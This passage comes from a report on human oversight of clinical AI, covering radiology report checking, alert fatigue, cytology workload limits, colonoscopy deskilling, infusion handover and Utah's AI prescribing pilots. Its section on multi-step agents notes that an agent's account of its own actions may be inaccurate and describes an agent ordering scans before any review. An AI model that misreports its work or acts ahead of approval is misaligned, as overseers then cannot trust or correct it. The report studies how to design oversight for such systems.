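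As with other checks, testing each program separately does not show whether they fail on the same cases, so the clinic needs to run the second program on cases the first got wrong. In this example, the second program would catch at least 47 of the 50 errors if the failures were unrelated, but only 10 if they were shared. Programs trained on similar scans are more likely to share weaknesses.

The same caution applies when one language model checks another. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8% to 15% of radiology outputs from single models contained invented information. Having several models check each other and look up reference material brought this rate close to zero, but only in controlled experiments on artificial or selected cases. Shin's second model caught every omitted emergency, which suggests that a different instruction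 can be enough to expose an omission. A different instruction would not help if the fact were missing from the material both models read.

### Language models that check reports

In an often-quoted early study, GPT-4 found 82.7% of the errors in a set of radiology reports, compared with 89.3% for senior radiologists, and took 3.5 seconds per report instead of 25. Shen, Wu and colleagues cite this result in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026) and ran a similar test on Chinese emergency reports with a newer model, DeepSeek-R1. It found 60.9% of planted errors with instructions alone and 84.4% with six example reports as well. Resident doctors found about half, and more senior radiologists found between 69% and 94%.

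The largest recent test, reported in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, used real errors made by radiologists. Two senior radiologists read 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming and found errors in 4.6% of them. Qwen3, which had done better than GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro in a preliminary round, flagged 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of its flags were correct. On 300 of those reports, Qwen3 identified 96% of the errors and worked about ten times as fast as three radiologists, who identified 45% to 67%.

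Software now does better than many radiologists at proofreading, though the Kunming comparison exaggerates the gap. Readers who spotted an error got credit only if they also put it in the right one of five categories. The radiologists also worked without the images and patient history they would normally use.

All of these errors were visible in the text, such as "left" in one paragraph and "right" in another. If a radiologist overlooks a tumour and never mentions it, the report is still consistent, and a model that reads only the text can't detect the omission. When a hospital uses AI to draft reports, a fluent draft may contain few contradictions and still omit the most important finding, so a person or another program has to look at the image.

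### False alarms and alert fatigue

The share of a checker's flags that are correct is called its positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on how common errors are:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

If a checker has a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 95%, then 94% of its flags are correct in a test where half the reports have errors. In a hospital where 5% of reports have errors, only 47% of the same checker's flags are correct.

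Shen's team ran DeepSeek-R1 on 800 real reports that nobody had yet reviewed. Only 56.5% of its flags were correct, with 117 real errors and about 90 false alarms. At that rate, a senior radiologist who reviews 100 reports a day would get about 26 flags, 11 of them false. At the rates in the Kunming study, the same radiologist would get about five flags a day and one false flag every two days. One system described by Yi's team does much worse than either, even after an added verification stage raised the share of correct flags from 6.3% to 15.9%. A reader still has to open about six flags to find one error, down from about 16.

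People who see too many unhelpful warnings stop reading them, a problem called alert fatigue. In the Septra case, the doctor and the pharmacist both clicked past a correct warning. Court's group therefore wants alerts to appear while the user is still filling in the form and can act on them. A warning about the margin is much more useful at that point than after the plan is finished.

A clinic should also fix the causes of repeated alerts. In Semeniuk and Wroe's department, two planners had naming errors in 30% and 36% of their plans, while the others' rates were between 1.5% and 6.5%. The two had misunderstood the department's naming rules. Explaining the rules to them would remove many trivial red marks and make a red mark for a wrong prescription easier to notice.

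### Displays of confidence

Software can show a confidence score for each output so that reviewers know where to look. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that outputs scored at 90% are right about 90% of the time.

Even a calibrated confidence display can reduce the number of errors reviewers catch if it makes them check the unmarked outputs less carefully. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer who sees no confidence labels catches 40% of them, or 80. Now suppose the software marks 1,000 outputs as uncertain, and the reviewer catches 70% of the errors among those but only 10% among the rest. If the marked outputs include 120 of the 200 errors, the reviewer catches 92, a small improvement. If they include only 60, the reviewer catches 56, which is worse than having no display. Breast-cancer detection dropped when AI prompts failed to mark a tumour, which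 suggests that this danger is real.

People may also ignore the label, as some pathologists did when they followed wrong predictions that the software had marked as uncertain. A label describes only the software's own work. The RPA could locate the prostate correctly and still plan with a margin that someone mistyped.

Language models' prose sounds confident whether or not the content is right. Sánchez considers it plausible that this makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested it directly.

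### Deciding before seeing the answer

If a suggestion can lead a reviewer away from the right answer, an obvious remedy is to hide it until the reviewer has decided. The Swedish mammography trial did something similar with the software's marks on suspicious areas.

People who decide before seeing the software's answer can still be misled by it. The physicians who tested CORA, the dermatology system, first decided alone, then abandoned some correct answers after seeing the system's. They corrected many more wrong ones, so a rule against changing their answers would have done more harm than good. Deciding first also gives the clinic a record of both answers, so it can see when the software changed someone's judgement and ask for a reason or a second opinion in those cases.

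Reviewers take longer when they form their own opinion before seeing the automated answer. If a radiologist needs four minutes to read a scan and one minute to check a finished answer, deciding first takes five minutes instead of one, which uses up everything the automation saved. Deciding first makes most sense where an error would be serious and the reviewer can form an opinion quickly.

A physicist could write down a few expected values before opening a radiotherapy plan, even though nobody can work out a whole plan in their head. For a prostate patient, these might be the prescribed dose, the protocol's margins and anything unusual about the patient. This would take a minute or two. It would have made the two physicists who never considered margins think about them, but it would not have made the margins any easier to measure.

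### How fast people may work

Reviewers also need enough time, and in cervical screening US law limits how fast they can work. A cytotechnologist examines cells from a Pap test under a microscope for signs of cancer or precancerous changes. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on women harmed by missed abnormalities, and on laboratories where staff read about 200 slides a day or more. Congress passed a law the next year, and the resulting regulations set a limit of 100 slides a day. Birdsong (2012) notes that no robust evidence supported any particular number, but that some limit was clearly needed.

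The figure of 100 is a maximum. Gagnon (2012) explains in *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* that a supervisor must set each person's limit based on their performance and reassess it every six months.

Partial automation made workload harder to count. The ThinPrep Imaging System scans each slide and selects 22 small fields of view for the cytotechnologist to examine. If they all look normal, the cytotechnologist can report the slide as negative. If any looks abnormal, someone must examine the whole slide. The FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload* counts a slide as 0.5 if a person examines only the selected fields, 1 if they examine the whole slide by hand, and 1.5 if they do both. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016) converts these to 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2 minutes per slide, based on an eight-hour day.

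If f is the share of machine-scanned slides that also get a full examination, the number of slides a person may read in a day is

100 / (0.5 + f)

The rule allows 133 slides if a quarter get a full examination, 143 if a fifth do, and 200 if none do, so people can read more slides if they examine fewer of them fully.

*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) found that people speed up this way. For eight weeks, three cytotechnologists in Indianapolis only read machine-scanned slides. They worked at their usual speed, then as fast as they felt was safe, and finally aimed to go about 15% faster. Colleagues reread every slide.

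| | Usual speed | Fastest phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 88 | 118 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined fully | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Abnormal slides missed | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The rise in missed slides could be chance (p = 0.08), and the sample was only three people. The share reported as abnormal in the fastest phase was also 8.6%, not 8.3%, according to the paper's individual results. But the participants' own accounts explain the numbers well. They said they had raised their threshold for calling a cell abnormal and ignored subtle signs that would normally have prompted a full examination. Two used a timer. Sometimes they could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier.

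People still missed abnormal cells when the machine showed them the right place to look. According to Elsheikh, in most of the misses at high speed, the abnormal cells were visible in at least one of the fields the machine had selected.

These cytotechnologists stayed well below the legal limit. By the FDA's counting method, their usual workload was about 66 slides a day and their fastest about 83. According to an article in CAP Today, the American Society of Cytopathology recommends stricter limits, with a laboratory average of no more than 70 counted slides and no more than seven hours of screening a day. It also recommends fully examining at least 15% of machine-scanned slides or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal results, whichever is higher. Without this minimum, the easiest way to work faster would be to fully examine fewer slides. The Wadsworth Center (2026) has proposed a limit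 of 80 Pap slides a day for laboratories that test New York patients.

A newer system seems at first to contradict the Indianapolis study. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes software that shows a gallery of suspicious cells on a screen. Typical review times among 12 cytologists ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case, and the faster cytologists missed no more than the slower ones. The FDA counts each review as half a slide, which allows 200 reviews a day.

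That comparison is between different people, and some may be fast because they are good. It does not show what happens when the same person has to speed up, which a manager setting a quota needs to know. The cytologists were also not reading full-time for the study, and more than 30% of their cases were abnormal, about three times the share in Indianapolis.

Gutierrez has proposed giving each cytotechnologist weights based on how long they took over recent slides. This would be fairer than one rule for everyone, but weights based only on time would reward people for rushing. A radiotherapy department that limits how many plans a physicist reviews would face the same problem. It should count a difficult plan as more than one, and measure how many errors reviewers catch as well as how quickly they work.

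### Reviewing an agent that takes several steps

An AI agent is software that plans a series of actions, carries them out, and uses the results to choose what to do next. Yi and colleagues describe a design from the Mayo Clinic for patients with serious injuries. In one example, the agent detects bleeding in the brain, looks up the patient's blood tests, finds that the blood is clotting too slowly, and writes a report that recommends involving neurosurgery.

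A doctor who sees only the finished report can judge whether the recommendation follows from the findings, but not whether the findings are right. The blood test might be three weeks old. To check the agent's work, the doctor needs to see more:

| What to show | In this example | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Actions taken | Read the scan, searched for clotting tests | The agent never checked which drugs the patient takes |
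| Sources used | The test result, with its date and the patient's name | The result is old or belongs to someone else |
| Next steps | Send the report, call neurosurgery | The agent is about to call the wrong team |
| A point at which to stop | Before the call goes out | Any of these, while they can still be corrected |

The list of actions should come from the hospital's own computer logs, because an agent's summary of what it did may be wrong. A record matters more when several agents work in sequence, as they do in 45% of the clinical multi-agent studies in a review that Yi's team cites, because a mistake by the first agent then reaches the last one as an established fact. Yi's team calls the difficulty of tracing a decision back through these agents "compound opacity".

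Some actions can also do harm before there is a final output to review. MIRA, an emergency-department agent tested in a simulated records system, orders scans by itself before it reaches a diagnosis. In a real hospital, a doctor who reviewed only the diagnosis would be too late to stop an unnecessary scan.

Pausing for approval at every step would bring back alert fatigue. If an agent takes 12 steps for each of 30 patients a day, someone would have to click "approve" 360 times. A more sensible design lets the agent read records and prepare drafts freely, but requires approval before it orders a test, changes a drug or contacts anyone. If the agent picks up a wrong result while reading, the error can affect every later step, but the doctor can still catch it at the next approval if the sources are on the screen.

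The best recent experiment on how people oversee agents comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but had a hidden defect. Although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, participants handed over defective code in 43 of the 71 tasks with hidden defects (61%). In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

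Frequent users of agents did no better than others. Skill in the programming language seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although each group had only six or seven people. If the same is true in medicine, a hospital should choose reviewers for their clinical knowledge rather than their familiarity with AI.

A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an occasional obvious error will not keep reviewers alert for the rest of the day.

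Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the difference is the time it takes to repair code. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed the defect (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. A hospital that measured oversight by counting clicks would therefore misjudge who was checking carefully.

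For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany, who expected AI agents to reduce routine administration but add monitoring, verification and handling of exceptions. They also expected to remain responsible for what the agents did. These are mostly predictions, since few hospitals use such agents yet, but they suggest that if a hospital holds a doctor responsible for an agent's actions, it has to schedule time for the doctor to check them and give the doctor the authority to stop the agent.

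## Keeping staff able to do the work and take over

A doctor with the time to check an agent's work and the authority to stop it still has to know what good work looks like. Once the agent has stopped, somebody has to finish the job, which takes a different ability. A reviewer may notice that an automatic outline cuts through the bladder, but the planner who takes over has to draw the bladder by hand on a busy afternoon, perhaps with tools they haven't used for a year.

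A person's ability to do a task and their ability to judge the result can decline separately. A planner who no longer builds plans might still recognise a bad one quickly but need all day to make a better one. Judgement seems to depend on experience. In Nealon's checklist study, physicists were much better than residents at noticing poor coverage of the target, but that doesn't show whether a physicist's judgement fades without practice. The best evidence on skill loss, the decline of a person's ability to do a task that automation now does, comes from colonoscopy and covers only the ability to do the task.

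### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI can help by marking suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were in a randomised trial, so the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with AI-off examinations from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, yet their detection rate without AI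 fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The drop varied a lot between centres. The figures after AI in this table follow from the paper's totals:

| Centre | Before AI | AI-off days after AI arrived | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
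| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

Centre 3 began with an unusually high rate. An unusually good three months is often followed by a more ordinary period even if nothing has changed, an effect called regression to the mean. Without Centre 3, the rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, which could be chance.

A heavier workload could also explain the drop in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may inspect the bowel more quickly, but the researchers had no data on inspection times and so could not adjust for this. The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas are less common in younger people, but the drop remained after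 the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

The results from days when doctors used AI are a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, no better than the 28.4% they found before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that skill loss may have lowered the results of the comparison groups in earlier trials, making AI look more useful than it is. But a change in workload or patient mix could also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

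Three months is a short time for someone with decades of experience to lose a skill, especially while still doing nearly half of all examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues use much the same argument to dismiss other changes over time, and it counts against skill loss too. If AI did cause the drop, a change in attention seems more likely than a loss of skill, since doctors who are used to marks on the screen may search less actively without them. The drop may also have mattered less than the headline result suggests, because the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

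### Studies that found no decline

Sánchez rates the Polish result as an early signal and found no other direct evidence. Two studies outside that review point the other way.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

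| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Experienced doctors did not perform better with AI, and they did not clearly perform worse once they no longer had it. The confidence interval includes a drop from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study makes a large loss unlikely but can't rule out a moderate one.

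The two studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. That would not help much if the software failed suddenly, because staff would have been using it the day before, like the doctors in Poland.

The second study comes from a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) found that adenoma detection in examinations without AI did not decline over three years. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving. But three years of extra practice could hide a small loss of skill, and the patients examined with and without AI may not have been comparable. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the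 group without AI and 16 in an equally large group with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the team attributes this gap mainly to differences between patients that the study had not measured.

Together, the studies don't establish that experienced doctors lose lasting skill by working with AI, but they give hospitals a reason to keep measuring how well people work without it.

### Trainees who never learn

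*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) distinguishes skill loss from two other risks. In "never-skilling", a trainee never develops an ability because AI does the work that would have taught it. In "mis-skilling", someone learns the AI's mistakes as if they were correct.

Missed learning may be a more serious risk for oversight than lost practice, because an experienced planner can refresh an old skill, while someone who never learned it must start from the beginning. Bainbridge had this worry about the second generation of plant operators. Automation also tends to take the easy cases, which beginners learn on.

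Evidence on skill gain is thinner than evidence on skill loss. Norway's inexperienced doctors did better with AI, but an analysis that allowed for differences between the doctors found almost no gain left once the AI was removed. The 36.3% in the table suggests a larger gain because the three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. The group had practised for about 17 months between the first and last phases, so they might have been expected to improve even without AI. All seven had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, so the result is weak evidence about complete beginners.

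Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. Doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than doctors who had trained conventionally. But the study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference. In ultrasound, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) found no direct evidence of skill loss among sonographers, but warned that trainees who learn only with AI may never be able to tell when the AI is wrong.

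### Taking over an infusion

A colonoscopist working with the AI switched off knows this from the start, but a nurse may have to take over from an automatic system halfway through treatment, while the patient's condition is changing.

Intensive care patients often receive several drugs at once through pumps that drip them into a vein. Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020) studied this work in a 20-bed English unit for *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, part of a University of York programme on autonomous systems. They wanted to understand the existing work that any further automation would have to fit into. The unit had about one nurse per patient. Nurses programmed each pump with the dose, rate and time, and the pump had built-in limits for each drug.

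The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) maps what people do in a process and how each task varies. Unlike failure mode and effects analysis, it treats variation as potentially useful. The team mapped 38 functions in workshops and walks through the unit, and found that the work often departed from the written procedure for good reasons. In an emergency, a doctor gave a spoken order and wrote the prescription afterwards. Nurses anticipated what a patient would need and prompted the doctor to order it. How thoroughly a second nurse checked a drug also varied. Staff sometimes used an intravenous site with early signs of infection because they needed access to a vein.

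A pump that could not start without a written prescription would delay urgent treatment, and one that adjusted doses using only the electronic record could miss a drug that a nurse had just given on a spoken order. The study covers one unit, and its authors were also its participants, so it can't show how common these practices are elsewhere. It also did not test an autonomous pump.

Suppose an automated pump adjusts a patient's insulin to keep blood sugar steady. Overnight it raises the rate from 2 to 9 units an hour because the patient is developing an infection. The blood sugar readings stay normal, so nothing looks wrong until the pump reaches its limit and sounds an alarm. A similar problem nearly destroyed an airliner off San Francisco in 1985. The autopilot had been compensating for a failed engine, and when the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and dived.

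The nurse therefore needs more than an alarm that reports high blood sugar. The screen should show the current rate, how it has changed and which readings led to the changes. It should also make clear what information the pump lacks, such as whether someone has stopped the patient's feed, and what the pump will do if nobody responds. It should show the upward trend long before the pump reaches its limit.

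The nurse then has to combine this with an understanding of the patient's condition. Nurses in *Situation awareness in intensive care unit nurses* (2022) said they collected the patient's history once, at the start of a shift, but followed vital signs and small changes continuously at the bedside. The 11 nurses interviewed for *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs* (2023) agreed that understanding a patient's problems changed which symptoms they looked for. A nurse who arrives when the alarm sounds lacks both the recent observations and the understanding of what to look for.

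An alarm is early enough only if

time until harm > time to notice + time to reach the patient + time to understand + time to act

If a syringe of noradrenaline, a drug that keeps blood pressure up, has 2 ml left and is running at 6 ml an hour, it will be empty in 20 minutes. A nurse who needs one minute to notice the alarm, one to arrive, ten to understand the situation and five to prepare a new syringe has three minutes to spare. If the nurse is busy with another patient for the first five minutes, the syringe will run out before the new one is ready.

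These times are invented, and a hospital should measure its own in a simulation. The English unit had shortened the last step by buying some drugs, including noradrenaline, ready to give. It also kept the third step short by having a nurse with nearly every patient. If a hospital employed fewer nurses because it had autonomous pumps, it would lengthen the step that is hardest to speed up.

### When the whole system stops

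An outage is easier to notice than a wrong plan, but during one it is hard for staff to do enough work by hand. When a ransomware attack led Ireland's public health service to shut down its computer systems in May 2021, hospitals went back to pen and paper.

In the Danish head-and-neck comparison, planning by hand took twice as long as planning with the software. A department that had cut its planning hours to match the software could produce only half as many plans during an outage, even if nobody had lost any skill. If its planners were out of practice and took three times as long as with the software, it could produce only a third as many.

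A five-day outage that halves capacity would leave two and a half days of unfinished work. If the department could then work 10% faster than usual, it would need 25 working days to catch up. It should decide in advance which patients come first and where to borrow staff. It also needs a copy of prescriptions and outlines stored elsewhere, since even a skilled planner can do little without them.

### Ways to keep in practice

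| Remedy | What it preserves | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled manual cases | Doing the task by hand | Staff time, and possibly worse results for those patients | Mixed, and indirect |
| Simulation | Handling rare failures, and judging wrong outputs | Staff time and preparing cases | A proposal in the colonoscopy debate |
| Rotation through manual work | Deeper skill in a few people | Cover when those people are away | Mostly reasoning from other work |
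| Outage drills | The department's ability to switch over | A slower day | Each drill reveals its own problems |

In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the AI off, in routine work or simulation, and separate reporting of hospitals' performance with and without AI. Separate reporting requires few resources and should come first, because it would show whether a hospital has a deskilling problem.

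Scheduling some cases for manual planning takes up little of the time that automation saves. If a department makes 1,000 plans a year and does one in 20 by hand, at the Danish rate of 32 extra minutes each, it spends about 27 extra hours a year, or 5% of the time saved. The effect on patients may matter more, because they could get a worse plan: the Danish oncologists nearly always preferred the automatic one. The planner can avoid this by making both plans and using the better one, which raises the extra time to about 53 hours a year.

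A colonoscopist can't examine the patient twice in the same way. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If that holds, turning AI off for 50 patients would mean missing adenomas in about four of them. Doctors like the experienced Norwegians, who gained nothing from AI, might miss almost no additional adenomas without it.

It is less clear that manual practice works. The Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI, far more than a practice scheme would require, and their detection rate still dropped. Either something else caused the drop or manual practice did not prevent it. Japanese doctors worked in a similar arrangement, and their performance did not decline.

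A schedule that maintains an expert's skill would also give a beginner far too little practice. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study that found trainees needed 325 colonoscopies in men, and more in women, to reach an adequate detection rate. If only unaided examinations counted, a trainee who did one in 20 without AI would need 6,500 examinations to complete 325 unaided ones. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov therefore suggest dedicated AI-off sessions for trainees, along with formal tests of competence. It would make sense to hold most of these sessions early in training.

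Radiotherapy is well suited to simulation, because a planner can replan an earlier patient's treatment and compare the result with the approved plan. Adding a wrong outline or a missing scan can test judgement as well as manual skill. Rotation helps when there are too few manual cases for all the planners. Fifty cases a year gives ten planners five each, or two planners 25 each. Two well-practised planners may be more useful in an outage than ten who are out of practice, though both could be away when it happens.

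A drill tests things that individual practice leaves out, such as whether anyone can find the paper forms or knows who decides which patients wait. At least one drill should start without warning, at a time when patients would not be at risk, because staff who expect an outage will prepare for it.

### Skills that can safely lapse

Hospitals cannot preserve every skill that software replaces, and trying to would waste time that patients need. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that when AI takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and focus more on other parts. A colonoscopist who spends less effort watching for polyps might spend more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this "skill reallocation" unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when AI is absent, faulty or misleading.

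They compare it to using calculators and autopilots. The calculator comparison supports their argument better than the autopilot one. In a published reply, Budzyń's team note that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying skills, and pilots still sometimes have to fly by hand.

Staff can safely lose a skill if nobody needs it to judge the software's output and a fallback is available before a patient comes to harm. The fallback must not fail along with the main system, as a second program on the same server would. It also has to cover both outages and unusual patients the software can't handle. High reliability is not enough, because software that works 99.5% of the time is still unavailable for about 44 hours a year. A planning department could probably manage without it for short stretches, but a patient on noradrenaline could not.

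Copying numbers between a spreadsheet and a planning system meets these conditions if a separate calculation still checks the dose. Building a dose plan by hand might meet them at a hospital that can send urgent cases to a nearby hospital with different software, though someone at the first hospital must still be able to plan for unusual patients. Outlining a tumour does not meet them, because an oncologist needs that skill to check every target the software draws.

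## Deciding when human review can be reduced

Oncologists have to stay skilled for as long as the hospital wants them to check every target. A hospital with good software will eventually ask whether they can check fewer. Utah is working through that question with prescriptions. Since January 2026, the state has let a few companies use AI to renew or prescribe drugs, under agreements that specify how many cases physicians must review before review is reduced.

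### Utah's staged pilots

Utah normally requires a licence to prescribe. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some rules for a year to let a company try something otherwise illegal. Doctronic, the first company to start, uses AI to renew clinicians' prescriptions for about 190 common drugs.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, describes how the software handles prescription renewals. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The software checks the photo against prescription records in the Surescripts network and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

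Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. It may not change doses or handle antipsychotics, and it must call in a clinician if a patient is suicidal, pregnant or showing signs of mania. Nolla Health's pilot began in October and is the first of the three in which AI starts a new treatment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). It prescribes creams and other topical drugs for mild to moderate acne. The stages below come from the Doctronic agreement, the Utah Department of Commerce's summary of the Legion agreement, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

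| Company | Physician reviews before the prescription goes out | Physician reviews afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |
| Legion | First 250 requests, with agreement above 98% | Next 1,000 requests, with agreement above 99% | A random sample each month |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | About the next 500 patients | Lighter review |

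In the first stage, physicians approve each case individually. In the middle stage, they still look at every case, but the patient may already have taken the drug. The last stage is an audit of a sample of cases. Exception review continues through all three stages because the software always sends some cases to a person.

Only Legion has a published pass mark. Doctronic's agreement lists things to measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no figure the company must reach.

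Press accounts of Doctronic's stages differ from the agreement. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would be a much tougher test than the agreement's 250 patients in all. Fierce Healthcare described a second stage in which the company samples 10% of cases, which would be a much weaker test than the agreement's review of every case.

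Nolla's first stage is the shortest, even though its prescriptions are new and no doctor has already decided that the patient should have the drug. The low risk of acne creams partly makes up for this. Nolla's medical adviser also told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but test cases can't show side effects that patients develop after treatment, such as a rash.

### Doctronic's first results

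Before the launch, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care visits, described in its proposal to the state. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Those visits were for new complaints, so they provide little evidence about whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug for another 90 days. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) called the evidence limited and noted in March that nobody planned an independent evaluation. The state has since started one.

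Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises the first results, released in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. Physicians thought 69% of the cases the AI escalated for clinical reasons needed escalation.

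The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. A sample of 200 recommended renewals, for example, would give a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 95% around the 91% figure.

The 97% agreement rate may be too high. A second physician looked only at the renewals the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the rate. A fair test would also send some of the accepted renewals to a second physician, who might find problems the first had missed.

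The same figures suggest that the first physicians' doubts were not purely random. Both physicians had doubts about 3% of renewals. If each had questioned a random 9%, both would have questioned only 0.8% (0.09 × 0.09). The second physician shared about a third of the first one's doubts, though this may be partly because they knew a colleague had raised them.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is a better standard than perfect agreement because physicians often differ on judgement calls, but it doesn't account for how serious the disagreements are. When two physicians disagree 9% of the time, they may be differing over whether a patient is due for a blood test, while an AI that disagrees with them just as often could be missing internal bleeding.

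Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first stage, with a physician approving every renewal. The programme around it has grown faster. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, listed four pilots by 9 October, the fourth from the company August AI. The slides mention about 40 more proposals.

### The medical board's objections

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, which they had learned of only after it started. Their main clinical argument was that a renewal is a medical decision, because someone has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works, and whether side effects or interactions have appeared. A patient who keeps renewing without that assessment could stay on the wrong treatment for years.

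The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The state promised to involve the board more. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group, and board members helped develop Nolla's pilot.

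The reply is a good argument against stopping the first stage, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later stages. If every renewal needs a clinical assessment, those stages depend on whether the AI can make that assessment alone. Having a physician make it too, as happens now, does not show whether the AI can.

In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gave the state's fuller answer, arguing that the board was comparing the AI with an ideal. In ordinary practice, a covering doctor often works through a queue of renewal requests without looking closely at recent tests, and pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill using only their own records. The memo concedes that there is little national data on how closely doctors look, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's pilot covers. Surescripts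 might not show failing kidneys or a drug that a hospital stopped last month, even when a doctor's full record does.

The memo nevertheless recommends only encouraging patients to share their records or have a free video visit, because requiring either would exclude some of the people who most need the service. About 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. The memo considers encouragement safe enough partly because physicians review every renewal in the first stage. They will no longer do so in the later stages, so the state should revisit the decision before Doctronic reaches them.

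### How much 250 clean cases prove

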